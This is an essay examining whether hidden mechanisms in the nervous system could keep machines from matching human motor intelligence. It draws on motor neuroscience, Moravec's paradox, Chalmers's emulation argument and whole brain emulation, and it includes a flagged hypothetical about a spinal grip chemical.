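# Could undiscovered brain mechanisms stop machines from matching human motor skill?

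## What motor intelligence is and what it would mean for a machine to match it

Motor intelligence is the ability to choose, carry out, correct and learn bodily movements that achieve goals in varied and unfamiliar conditions. People use it when they cross rough ground, button a shirt or feel for a key at the bottom of a bag. Neuroscientists only partly understand the system that produces these movements, and roboticists have not yet built a machine with the same range. Perhaps these facts are connected because the nervous system or the body contains a hidden mechanism, one nobody has discovered, that machines would need to match human skill. One response is that if nothing in the system stays hidden, a machine can in principle do whatever the system does. Judging this response requires an outline of how the system works and clear definitions of "human-level" and "possible", which people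 use in several senses.

### Taking a cup from a shelf

Suppose someone wants a cup behind a teapot on a crowded shelf. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026), a survey of what robot designers might borrow from neuroscience, describes the route such an act takes through the nervous system. Prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, keeps the goal active. The supplementary motor area, further back, holds the sequence of steps: reach, grasp, lift, draw back. Premotor cortex can hold several possible reaches at once, perhaps one around the teapot and one over it, and these compete until activity for one grows and suppresses the rest. Primary motor cortex is the last cortical stage before the spinal cord. About a million nerve fibres descend to the cord, most of them from this area.

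Structures outside the cortex also shape the command. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain, hold the movement back until it is time to move. The cerebellum, at the back of the skull, receives a copy of each outgoing command and, according to the leading theory, predicts how the movement will feel and look before sensory feedback arrives. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, sends commands that keep the body upright while the arm extends.

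All these streams meet at the motor neurons of the spinal cord, where reflex signals from sensors in the muscles join them. The motor neurons send each muscle a command for how hard to pull, which doesn't specify the hand's position. Muscles come in opposing pairs. The difference between their pulls turns the joint and the sum stiffens it, so a person can move along the same path with a slack arm or a braced one, though a slack arm gives way if it brushes the teapot. Once the hand closes around the cup, receptors in the fingertips respond to any slip, while sensors in the muscles contribute to proprioception, the sense of the position, movement and effort of one's own body.

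The route is less fixed than this outline suggests. Zhang and Deng point out that each area takes part in more than one stage. They also cite experiments in which rats needed primary motor cortex to learn a lever-press skill but could then perform it without that area, unless they had to reorder the sequence while performing it. So a practised movement and a new one may depend on different parts of the brain even when they look alike.

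### Why delay forces the brain to predict

Sensory feedback from the body arrives late. According to *Predicting Perturbed Human Arm Movements in a Neuro-Musculoskeletal Model*, the quickest reflex response to an unexpected push on the arm comes after about 20 to 50 milliseconds, and a second response after 50 to 100. *Visually-updated hand state estimates modulate the proprioceptive reflex* explains that the second response runs mainly through the cortex and changes with the person's task. Zhang and Deng report that people tighten their grip 74 milliseconds after an object slips, and change the path of their hand 100 to 150 milliseconds after a visible target is moved. A fast reach lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. Most of the delay is travel time along the nerves, which Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, put at about 10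 milliseconds for a shrew and 100 for an elephant.

Late information can make a movement unstable. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* (Cabaraux, Gandini and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical controller that pushes a hand towards a target until the signals show that it has arrived. By then the hand has gone past. The controller pulls it back, again too late, and the hand swings back and forth.

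A little arithmetic gives the size of the problem. Let *x* be the distance still to go, and let the controller set the speed of the hand at *k* times the distance in the latest report, which is τ seconds old:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

If the cup is 20 centimetres away, *k* = 10 per second and τ = 0.1 seconds, the hand sets off at 2 metres per second and reaches the cup after 100 milliseconds. At that moment the delayed report still shows a gap of 20 centimetres, so the hand travels another 10 centimetres before it turns back. In this model, which ignores the weight of the arm, the swings die away if *k*τ is below π/2 (about 1.57) and grow without limit if it is above. A controller that relies on the delayed report alone can avoid the swings only by moving slowly.

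People reach quickly and still stop at the cup. The standard explanation is that the brain uses a forward model, which estimates the body's current state by taking the last reported state and adding the effect of the commands issued since. In the example, the controller would take the reported 20 centimetres, subtract the distance its commands must have moved the hand in the last tenth of a second, and set the speed by the remainder. The hand then slows as it nears the cup and does not overshoot. The estimate can drift, so the controller still uses each delayed report to correct it. In the version that Tanaka and colleagues describe, the brain combines prediction and report, weighting each by its reliability, a method engineers call a Kalman filter.

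There is good evidence that brains compensate for delay in some such way. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* reports an experiment in which monkeys steered a cursor across a screen with signals recorded from their brains. Visual information took 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded neurons in one animal and 133 in another. If the monkeys had aimed from the cursor position they had last seen, their commands would have pointed most accurately at the target from where the cursor had been 100 or 133 milliseconds earlier. Instead, the commands pointed most accurately from the cursor's current position. No arm moved the cursor, so springy muscles and spinal reflexes cannot explain the result. A more familiar sign of prediction is that a touch from one's own hand feels weaker than the same touch from an outside source. *Brief Temporal Perturbations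 in Somatosensory Reafference Disrupt Perceptual and Neural Attenuation* attributes this effect to a prediction made from a copy of the motor command.

Where the prediction takes place is less certain. Patients with cerebellar damage behave somewhat like the delayed controller. When asked to touch their nose, they may overshoot, hit the cheek and oscillate before the finger settles, as Cabaraux and colleagues describe. Tanaka and colleagues note that magnetic stimulation over the cerebellum during a reach made healthy people miss the target. These findings show that accurate movement depends on the cerebellum, but not what the cerebellum computes. Tanaka and colleagues favour the forward model, but acknowledge rival proposals that the cerebellum keeps time or generates patterns over time.

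### Known and unknown unknowns

That dispute is an example of a known unknown, a question that researchers can already state but cannot yet answer. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons in no more than a tenth of its volume. Zhang and Deng write that the function of so many neurons remains unsettled, and they explicitly adopt the view that it is prediction. Researchers know roughly which experiments would test that view.

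An unknown unknown is a fact that matters to the outcome but that nobody has yet thought to ask about. Nobody can give a current example, because naming one would make it a known unknown. The field's history shows that a confident account can leave out something large. According to a mid-2000s MIT Technology Review profile of the neuroscientist Mitsuo Kawato, most neuroscientists for years found it ridiculous that neurons might calculate the relation between commands and movements. They thought that the brain sent simple signals and that muscles and reflexes largely explained the rest. A hidden mechanism could be a known unknown or an unknown unknown, and it is far easier to plan around if researchers already know where in the system the gap in their understanding lies.

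### What the word "intelligence" adds

One entry in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to "relatively new situations in life". The definition of motor intelligence that opens this section applies the same idea to the body, so it requires more than good control of a given movement. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, observe that motor neuroscience has concentrated on how the nervous system optimises single, simple movements, whereas animals make a great many movements, reuse parts of old skills in new ones and change goals as they go. Reaching for the cup once is easy, but it gets harder when someone has moved the teapot or the cup turns out to be full.

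Strength and speed are therefore poor measures. In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). An earlier Honor robot had five-fingered hands, but this one had simple blade-like appendages that would have been little use for picking things up. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) adds that another machine hit a barrier, that one fell at the line, and that about 60 per cent of the field ran under remote human control. The winning time is a real achievement in locomotion, but running is a small part of what a human runner can do with a body. Similarly, an industrial arm can paint car doors all day but can do nothing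 outside its program.

### Human-level at what, and by what means

"Human-level" may refer to one task, a fixed range of tasks such as the chores of one kitchen, or new tasks in new places, such as opening an unfamiliar latch in a stranger's kitchen or using a tool the machine has never held. The Honor robot has passed on the first reading. Only the last fits the definition of motor intelligence, and it is also the hardest to test. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a problem for any account of intelligence as adaptation to an environment. Performance varies between environments, so a complete score would require a test in every one, and any shorter list is a biased sample of the world. A claim of human-level motor skill therefore always extrapolates from the places where the machine was tested.

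The standard also depends on which human we choose, since a concert pianist plays far better than someone who has never touched a keyboard. For everyday movement we can use an ordinary adult, and there is some reason to think this standard is consistent. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that people differ little in abilities that have been under strong natural selection for a long time, and he counts perception and movement among them.

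*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes the best-known test, the "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal, whether a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living animal. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. The test is stricter than it needs to be in one respect, since a robot that fetched cups more smoothly than any person would be easy to tell apart and would fail. But passing depends only on what the machine achieves, regardless of how it does so.

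That is the standard of functional replication, which is to match what a system achieves by whatever internal means. Emulation is more demanding because it must match what the system achieves by copying its internal workings at some chosen level of detail. Choosing that level is itself a problem. Zador and colleagues say the greatest challenge for their programme is to work out which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry matter and which AI researchers can disregard. Kawato's humanoid robot DB illustrates the difference between replication and emulation. It could reach out and pat a toy dog, using a "brain" that filled several racks of computers, but MIT Technology Review notes that its way of doing a task might have had little to do with a person's.

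Delay illustrates the difference between an emulation of the brain and a functional replica. The servo loops in a robot's joints can correct an error up to a thousand times a second, so a robot arm does not need a cerebellum to make up for slow nerves. But the large learned policies that now direct many robots can introduce delays of their own (a policy is the rule that turns sensor reports into the next action). Zhang and Deng report that these policies take 50 to 300 milliseconds to produce an output. The fastest are quicker than the 100 to 150 milliseconds a person needs for a visual correction, while the slowest take at least twice as long as a person. Designers may therefore want a predictor to compensate, but it need not resemble the brain's. An undiscovered detail of cerebellar tissue would undermine an emulation that depended on it, but it would be a problem for a functional replica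 only if nothing else could do the same job.

### Three senses of "possible"

Saying that a machine could match human movement in principle means that physics and the theory of computation allow it. Whether anyone could afford to build such a machine, when it might be built, and whether current research is leading toward it are separate questions.

The first two are easy to confuse. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) cites the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete" as tasks that will probably stay hard for AI forever. A computer can solve any of them given enough time, but as far as anyone knows, the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that large cases are impractical. Someone who claimed the same of skilled movement would be saying that it takes too much computing time, not that it is impossible for a machine.

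Erdil roughly estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, a processor that Nvidia makes for AI. He assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, that each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and that each firing amounts to just one multiplication and addition. If he is right, the price of computing is no great obstacle. If neurons also compute in ways that this leaves out, the true figure is higher by an unknown amount. Machines compare less well on energy. Zador and colleagues put the brain's power use at about 20 watts, which comes to some 5 megawatt-hours over thirty years, while training the language model GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours.

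Erdil reasons that leading AI systems already have at least as much computing power and data as a brain, so the brain must have better algorithms wherever people still do better. He may be wrong about data in the case of robots, which have no equivalent of the written internet to learn from. Either way, a gap in method can last for decades and then close, and Narayanan's example is computer vision. Machine vision was possible in principle all along, and researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, but the breakthrough in recognising objects came around 2012, after they began to run those ideas on graphics processors.

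### Moravec's paradox

The idea that movement is especially hard for machines owes much to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could match adults fairly easily on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. His explanation was that evolution has refined the sensory and motor parts of the brain for a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that this is also why movement seems easier to people than reasoning.

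Erdil accepts part of this, but objects that age alone cannot be the explanation, because basic communication is also very old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that a skill must have been under strong selection for all that time. He also points out that the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, while the synapses of a brain hold perhaps 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have written motor skills into the brain connection by connection. Over the billion years, it could refine the brain's architecture, its way of learning and some basic instincts.

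Narayanan says nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks, score each for its difficulty to people and to AI, and look for an inverse relation. Researchers who find the paradox obvious have in effect left out two kinds of task. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, and nobody writes papers about them. Many others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both, and serious researchers tend to avoid them. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and among those an inverse relation is guaranteed. Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because the reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with fixed rules, and reasoning about open-ended matters has turned out to be hard for AI as well.

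The criticism seems right about the paradox as a general law, so the law can't be used to predict that robots will be slow to improve. The criticism doesn't affect the narrower observation, and Narayanan himself lists soccer among the things that people find easy and AI currently finds hard. Moravec's explanation describes a head start, which suggests that matching people will take a long time but not that there is a barrier. Narayanan goes further and writes that we know it is possible to teach AI such skills. He gives no argument for this claim, which is the one that a believer in hidden mechanisms would dispute.

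## The argument, premise by premise

An argument for Narayanan's claim would have to get from what people can do to what machines could do, and the usual bridge is the idea that nothing in the human system is hidden. No standard text sets this out for movement. Writers on brain emulation and artificial intelligence have published close relatives, though, and the version below is a reconstruction from them:

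1. Physical processes produce human movement.
2. The kinds of process that scientists already know about account for it.
3. A machine can reproduce each of those kinds well enough.
4. A machine that combined them would perform at human level.

So human-level motor intelligence is possible in principle for a machine.

The conclusion follows from the four premises if a machine that can reproduce each kind of process can also combine them. The disagreements are about the premises, which involve more assumptions than they seem to.

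### What each premise assumes

Premise 1 rules out a soul or vital force that moves the arm from outside physics, but it allows some non-physical things. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical. He finds little evidence for the strong form, in which a non-physical mind also steers the brain, and only that form conflicts with premise 1.

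Premise 2 is a claim about kinds of process. Neuroscientists disagree about what the cerebellum computes, but all sides describe neurons that fire, release chemicals and change the strength of their connections, so the dispute doesn't undermine the premise. The premise would be false if some kind of process were missing from the list.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, took that possibility seriously. He had noticed that computer models of living things never worked as well as the living things, and he considered four explanations. The models might have a few wrong settings, be too simple, have too little computing power, or lack something that nobody had yet imagined. The missing element could be "new stuff", an undiscovered property or ingredient of living matter, or "new mathematics", an undiscovered way of describing familiar matter. To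 illustrate new mathematics, Brooks imagined scientists from a society without computers finding a working one. He suspected that they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain what the machine was doing.

New stuff would make premise 2 false. New mathematics is a harder case, because the isolated scientists could know every kind of physical process in the computer and still not understand how it works. Whether those processes "account for" the computer's behaviour depends on what "account for" means. The argument requires only the weaker meaning, that the processes are enough to produce the behaviour, whether or not anyone can explain how. For example, a society that could copy the computer part by part would have a working computer without understanding it.

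"Reproduce" in premise 3 can mean simulating a process in software or building something that physically does it. Movement requires some of both, because a simulated muscle can't lift a real cup. "Well enough" allows some error. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny initial differences grow until a copy and its original are doing different things. They suggest that the error in the copy should instead be smaller than the noise in the original, so that the copy does something the original might have done. Movement requires no more than this, because nobody reaches for a cup in exactly the same way twice. The standard also varies with the purpose. Carboncopies, a non-profit that works on brain emulation, wants emulations for medical use to preserve the patient's sense of self, which a dishwashing robot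 doesn't need to do.

Premise 4 covers both the parts and how they are arranged. A newborn baby has nearly all the kinds of process that an adult has but can't button a shirt, so the machine would also need what people gain from growth and practice. This assumption is modest in principle, because people already have an arrangement that works, but producing one in a machine may take most of the effort.

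The premise also relies on a definition of "human level". After Chalmers gave an early version of his argument as a talk, a post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had refused to define the AI whose arrival he was predicting. In the published paper, he defines it as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. For movement, the standard remains an ordinary adult who faces new tasks in new places.

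### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers's argument is the closest published argument to the motor version. It has three premises: the human brain is a machine, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long, and if we emulate it, there will be AI. Its conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way, and he thinks every organ of the body appears to be one. He supports the claim about capacity by arguing that a simulation can follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as we like, and that a close enough simulation will emulate any machine. An emulation of the brain would then roughly replicate human patterns of behaviour. He counts that as intelligence here because he measures intelligence by physical outputs alone. This measure suits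 movement well, because a robot that reliably buttons shirts has the skill in question even if, as some philosophers object, a perfect imitation of behaviour might lack real understanding.

This argument has no equivalent of premise 2. A simulation of the brain's smallest physical parts would include any hidden mechanism they make up, much as a photocopy includes words that the person making it never read. An undiscovered process in chemistry or cell biology would therefore make no difference, but an undiscovered law of physics would, because the simulation would follow the wrong laws. Avoiding premise 2 this way would be extremely demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the computing power needed to rise rapidly as a simulation includes finer detail, and they warn that quantum limits on scanning may prevent anyone from collecting the data at the finest level.

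The paper defines a defeater, in the phrase "absent defeaters", as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disaster, disinclination and active prevention, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. The critic at Rationally Speaking understood the term in the talk much more broadly, as roughly anything that might get in the way. Chalmers notes that defining a defeater as anything that would prevent the outcome would make the conclusion almost trivial. If the nervous system contained something that no machine could match, people would never have had the capacity to create a matching system. A mechanism of that kind is therefore an objection to one of Chalmers's premises, and he can't set it aside as a defeater.

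Chalmers considers objections of this sort, including some critics' claim that the brain relies on processes that no ordinary computer program can carry out. He replies that engineers could build artificial systems that use the same processes, since his argument doesn't require the AI to be a conventional computer. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain uses non-mechanical processes that nobody can emulate or create artificially, in which case human-level AI may be impossible. He thinks the evidence is against this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

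Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Applied to movement, this argument counts somewhat against a blocking mechanism, because natural selection must have come across the mechanism and every embryo must assemble it from ordinary nutrients. Chalmers lists possible objections, including that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate. These two objections concern how hard the mechanism would be to find, and they give no reason to think that engineers couldn't build it once they had found it.

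### The assumptions behind whole brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom worked out what brain emulation would involve in practice, which is scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Their report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, lists the plan's assumptions. Most of them have a counterpart in the argument about movement.

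| Assumption in Sandberg and Bostrom | What it amounts to | Related premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicalism | Everything depends on the physical (convenient, they say, but not necessary) | 1 |
| Computability | A computer can work out brain activity, or at least everything in it that affects behaviour | 3 |
| Non-organicism | Builders need to know the parts and how they interact, without understanding the whole | 2, in its weaker meaning |
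| Scale separation | At some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops mattering | 3 |
| Component tractability | Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them | 2 and 3 |
| Simulation tractability | A computer that someone could really build can run the model | None, since it concerns cost |
| Brain-centredness | Accurate behaviour requires a simulation of the brain and some of the body, but not all of it | 4 |

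How much a hidden mechanism could disrupt whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, which lets researchers predict a system's large-scale behaviour without simulating its small-scale details. A laser is the standard example, because physicists can predict its behaviour without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict the large eddies without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains lacked scale separation at every level. Most participants at the workshop guessed that the right level to simulate lay somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

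Brain-centredness is more doubtful for movement than for thought. Neurons in the spinal cord learn too, so scanning only the brain would lose part of a person's control of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated brain might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but they warn that the simulated body could be essentially paralysed for months in the meantime. Scanning the cord as well would remedy this and add little work, because the cord has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow for a robot body, with an interface that turns the emulation's nerve signals into movement.

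Unlike Chalmers's particle-by-particle simulation, this plan depends on something close to premise 2, because people who scan a brain at a chosen level of detail will miss whatever they haven't thought to look for. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need signalling chemicals that were unknown in 2008, but they rated this problem as minor because they expected the new chemicals to be similar to known ones. Finding more items of familiar kinds is compatible with premise 2 as long as the kinds themselves are all known.

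Other writers cover the same points in a sentence. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that physics does not forbid machines with human versatility if we accept that a system computationally identical to the brain's neural connections would have the same abilities. This assumes a narrow form of premise 2, in which the connections are what matters. He adds that the contribution of the body and its surroundings is far from settled. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, accepts without argument that powerful enough computers can in principle do any cognitive task that a brain can, then estimates how powerful they would have to be.

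### Kelvin and the defeat of vitalism

Another way to support the argument is to point to history. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, an essay that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin. In a passage printed in 1894, Kelvin called the influence of living things on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". His two examples were voluntary movement, in which he thought life directed the motions of particles, and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed.

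According to the If Anyone Builds It essay, Kelvin mistook his own ignorance for a property of life, and people who think intelligence is beyond machines are repeating the mistake. Kelvin had never seen an X-ray image of DNA and did not know that sliding fibres shorten a muscle when a nerve signal arrives. Ignorance about a tossed coin is likewise a fact about the observer, not the coin. Since fire and biochemistry were also puzzling and turned out to have ordinary parts, we should expect the same of the brain, and expect engineers to build machines that do what it does.

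The diagnosis of Kelvin seems right. He was fair to say that science had not yet reached the matter, but that gap in knowledge gave him no good reason to say that the results of life were infinitely different from anything that chance meetings of atoms could produce.

However, the story doesn't support premise 2. Kelvin was right that something was missing from the science of his day, and the sliding fibres were a hidden mechanism in the sense at issue here. A Victorian who claimed that the known kinds of process accounted for movement would have been wrong. The history instead supports the claim that hidden mechanisms turn out to be ordinary physics and chemistry once someone finds them.

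Even that claim rests on a favourable sample. The essay's examples are mysteries that scientists have solved, and unsolved ones such as consciousness can't count for or against it yet. Explaining something also doesn't guarantee that we can build it. Friedrich Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828, the textbook case against vitalism, did involve making something, but only a single compound, and according to the essay's own notes, some historians think it played a fairly small part. In *What is it that makes something alive?*, Brooks describes a larger gap between explaining and building. Molecular biologists have explained the mechanisms of life with great success, yet nobody has built a machine that is alive, and he takes this as evidence that we don't really understand what being alive requires.

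Brooks also shows that someone can suspect a hidden mechanism without being a vitalist. When he first raised the worry, in an interview published as *The Deep Question* (1997), he said he meant nothing outside biology or chemistry. The defeat of vitalism has little force against that kind of sceptic, because both sides already agree that the brain has ordinary parts. The essay also treats it as now obvious that a computer can direct a robot arm at least as well as a brain directs a limb, which, for movement, is the conclusion in dispute.

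### What follows if something is hidden

Suppose that premise 2 is false, and that next year someone discovers a new kind of process in the spinal cord that contributes to every reach. A sceptic might reason like this:

If nothing is hidden, machines can match human movement.
Something is hidden.
So machines cannot match human movement.

This is the fallacy called denying the antecedent. According to the original argument, the absence of hidden mechanisms, together with the other premises, is enough for machines to succeed. That does not rule out their succeeding in some other way. Similarly, a complete recipe is enough for a cook to make a dish, but she may still manage if a page is missing. The missing step may be optional, she may work it out by trial, or another technique may work just as well.

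The sceptical conclusion depends on the converse claim, that machines can match people only if nothing is hidden. This is false as a general rule about human abilities. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by processing 200 million possible moves a second. Brooks thinks people probably don't play chess that way, and the programmers didn't have to find out how Kasparov chose his moves. Kasparov still said that the machine seemed to play as though it had a plan. The Honor robot's half-marathon is a narrower example from movement, since its builders didn't need a full account of how people run.

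A discovery in the spinal cord would still matter, because it would remove premise 2's support for the conclusion. Anyone who believed the conclusion only because of premise 2 would have to find another reason or suspend judgement.

### The argument without premise 2

Another version of the argument doesn't require anyone to know what remains undiscovered. It replaces premises 2 and 3 with the single claim that a machine can reproduce or replace every mechanism that human-level movement needs, discovered or not. The conclusion still follows if a machine that combined these reproductions and replacements would perform at human level.

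The new claim has a simple logical form. Let *N*(*m*) mean that people need mechanism *m* in order to move as well as they do, *R*(*m*) that a machine can reproduce it, and *S*(*m*) that a machine can use a substitute. The claim is then

for every *m*: if *N*(*m*), then *R*(*m*) or *S*(*m*)

and it is false only if

for some *m*: *N*(*m*), and not *R*(*m*), and not *S*(*m*).

The last line sets three conditions for a blocking mechanism: people need it, no machine can reproduce it, and nothing else can do its job. "Need" here means only that a person who lost the mechanism would fall below the ordinary human standard. Losing the ability to learn new movements would count as falling below it, even if old movements survived. If "need" meant that no system of any design could do without the mechanism, the first condition would overlap with the third. "Machine" has to exclude living organisms,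 because having a child reproduces every mechanism of human movement, which would make the question trivial.

A single mechanism must meet all three conditions to block machines. The chance that a particular discovery will do so is therefore no greater than the chance that it meets the least likely condition, but the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of mechanisms still undiscovered. The last condition is especially hard to establish. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is required. Similarly, a sceptic has to rule out every substitute design that anyone might try, since one that works would be enough to prove the sceptic wrong.

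The rebuilt argument also has a weakness. Its main claim is so close to the conclusion that anyone who doubts one will doubt the other, and it generalises about mechanisms that nobody has discovered. The claim therefore needs independent support. Premise 1 helps, because other physical systems might be able to carry out a physical process. The record of hidden mechanisms that turned out to be ordinary chemistry also supports the claim. Together they make it plausible but don't prove it.

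Even if machines can replace each mechanism separately, they may not be able to replace all of them at once. Suppose three substitutes work well alone but each adds 50 milliseconds of delay. If the signal passes through them in sequence, the total delay is 150 milliseconds, about as slow as a person's visual corrections. Substitutes might also compete for power or for space in the hand. A sceptic could therefore accept that no single mechanism stops machines from matching human skill but argue that some set of mechanisms does. The same three conditions would then apply to the set.

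### An invented case: washing wet glasses

An imaginary discovery can illustrate how the conditions work. Suppose that whenever an object slips slightly in the hand, cells in the spinal cord release a chemical that strengthens the grip reflex for about a minute. Someone washing glasses would then hold them more firmly as the slips add up, and relax after drying the last one. Suppose also that researchers have missed this because their grip experiments last only a few seconds. No such chemical is known, and the figures below are also invented.

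Experimenters could test whether people need the signal by blocking the chemical with a drug and watching volunteers wash glasses. If the volunteers notice the suds and squeeze harder on purpose, the signal is convenient but not necessary, and the case fails. If they instead start to drop one glass in ten, where before they dropped one in a thousand, the signal meets the condition, at least for washing up.

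The next question is whether a machine could reproduce it. If each slip adds one unit and the level *c* then decays over about a minute, its behaviour between slips is

d*c*/d*t* = −*c*/60

with time in seconds. One minute after a single slip, 37 per cent of the chemical remains, and after three minutes 5 per cent. A robot's controller can keep the same record by storing one number, adding 1 to it at every slip and multiplying it by 0.9835 every second. It then sets the strength of the grip reflex according to that number. Sandberg and Bostrom would presumably class the chemical with the unknown signals that they rated as a minor problem. If it also had to drift through the fluid between cells, they would call the problem medium, because the model would need to include the fine geometry of the tissue. To meet the condition for a blocking mechanism, the chemical would have to work in some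 way that no computer could follow and that no engineer could build into a device.

Suppose that it does. Perhaps its effect depends on the position of every molecule in the cell, so a model that left out any detail would be inadequate. An emulation of the spinal cord would then fail, possibly in a confusing way. Brooks describes a simulation of falling objects whose programmers have left out mass. The objects fall correctly, and the mistake appears only when they collide. Similarly, an emulated hand without the chemical would pass every test that lasted a few seconds but start dropping glasses after a minute of washing dishes.

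A robot that only had to wash the glasses could manage without the chemical. Its designers could fit rubber fingertips, use a camera to detect suds, or have the controller estimate the friction from each slip and adjust the grip at once. They might choose one of these because the robot kept breaking glasses, without ever learning that the human spinal cord solves the problem with a chemical.

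## Whether neuroscience can know that nothing is hidden

Premise 2 claims that the list of known kinds of process in the nervous system is complete, so its defenders can't ignore an undiscovered chemical, even if a robot could wash dishes without it. The claim is hard to establish because nothing marks the end of the list. Researchers can still collect evidence once they have decided what belongs on the list. They can check how often past discoveries revealed a really new kind of process, or they can build an animal from the known parts and see whether it moves properly.

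### What a complete list would contain

In the philosophy of neuroscience, the view closest to premise 2 is what Gold and Stoljar (1999) call the neuron doctrine, which holds that a successful theory of the mind will be solely neuroscientific. *A neuron doctrine in the philosophy of neuroscience* argues that the doctrine's supporters conflate two versions of it. In the trivial version, "neuroscience" means cognitive neuroscience, which may borrow any concept from biology, psychology or the physical sciences. The doctrine is then just the claim that the mind is a biological phenomenon and that science will explain it, which few scientists would dispute. In the radical version, "neuroscience" means only the anatomy, physiology and chemistry of the nervous system. Those sciences would eventually explain the mind by themselves, and linguistics and psychology would prove to be temporary substitutes.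 Gold and Stoljar examine three arguments for the radical version and reject them all.

One of their examples of the confusion is a passage in which Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski treat the claim that high-level properties depend on low-level ones as equivalent to the claim that low-level properties can explain the high-level ones. An earthquake depends on the particles in the ground, but no sensible explanation of it describes each particle.

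A list of the mechanisms of movement can be trivial in the same way. If the list is just "whatever happens in the nervous system and the body", it already covers any new discovery, but nobody could build anything from it. Premise 2 needs a list definite enough to be wrong, with entries such as neurons that fire, synapses that change in strength, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and muscles that pull.

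Premise 2 is still weaker than the radical neuron doctrine because it requires only that the listed processes be enough to produce movement, as the particles in the ground are enough to produce an earthquake. If explaining how a person catches a ball will always require psychological concepts such as goals and attention, the radical doctrine is false, but premise 2 could still be true.

Complete understanding would be a much higher standard. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries gives three conditions for it: the amount to know about the brain must be finite, scientists must be able to physically access it, and they must be able to understand what they find. He doubts all three, and notes that even if each had a 79% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be less than half (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

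Premise 2 does not need two of these conditions. Humphries's case against a finite amount of knowledge comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that every good explanation raises the question of why it holds. Those questions could continue forever without adding a process to the list. Understanding is also unnecessary if someone can copy the parts without it. The condition about access does matter. Researchers might have to record from a large share of the neurons in a human brain while stimulating another large share, with light as the only tool precise enough. In that case, Humphries expects the light to scatter too much in the tissue to give a clear signal, and to heat the neurons enough to change their firing.

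### Unconceived alternatives

Even with full access, scientists would have to think of the right thing to look for. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to doubt that they would. Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out every other explanation they can think of. This works only if they have thought of the true explanation. Stanford argues that they repeatedly haven't, and have instead accepted the best theory they had without thinking of a very different one that the evidence of the time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted.

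Heredity is one of Stanford's main cases. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and form the same parts in the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never really considered that parents and children might resemble each other because they had both developed from the same inherited material. If such failures have been common, today's scientists are probably also missing alternatives. Even if a neuroscientist rules out every rival explanation she can think of for a quick correction of the arm, the true explanation may be one that hasn't occurred to her.

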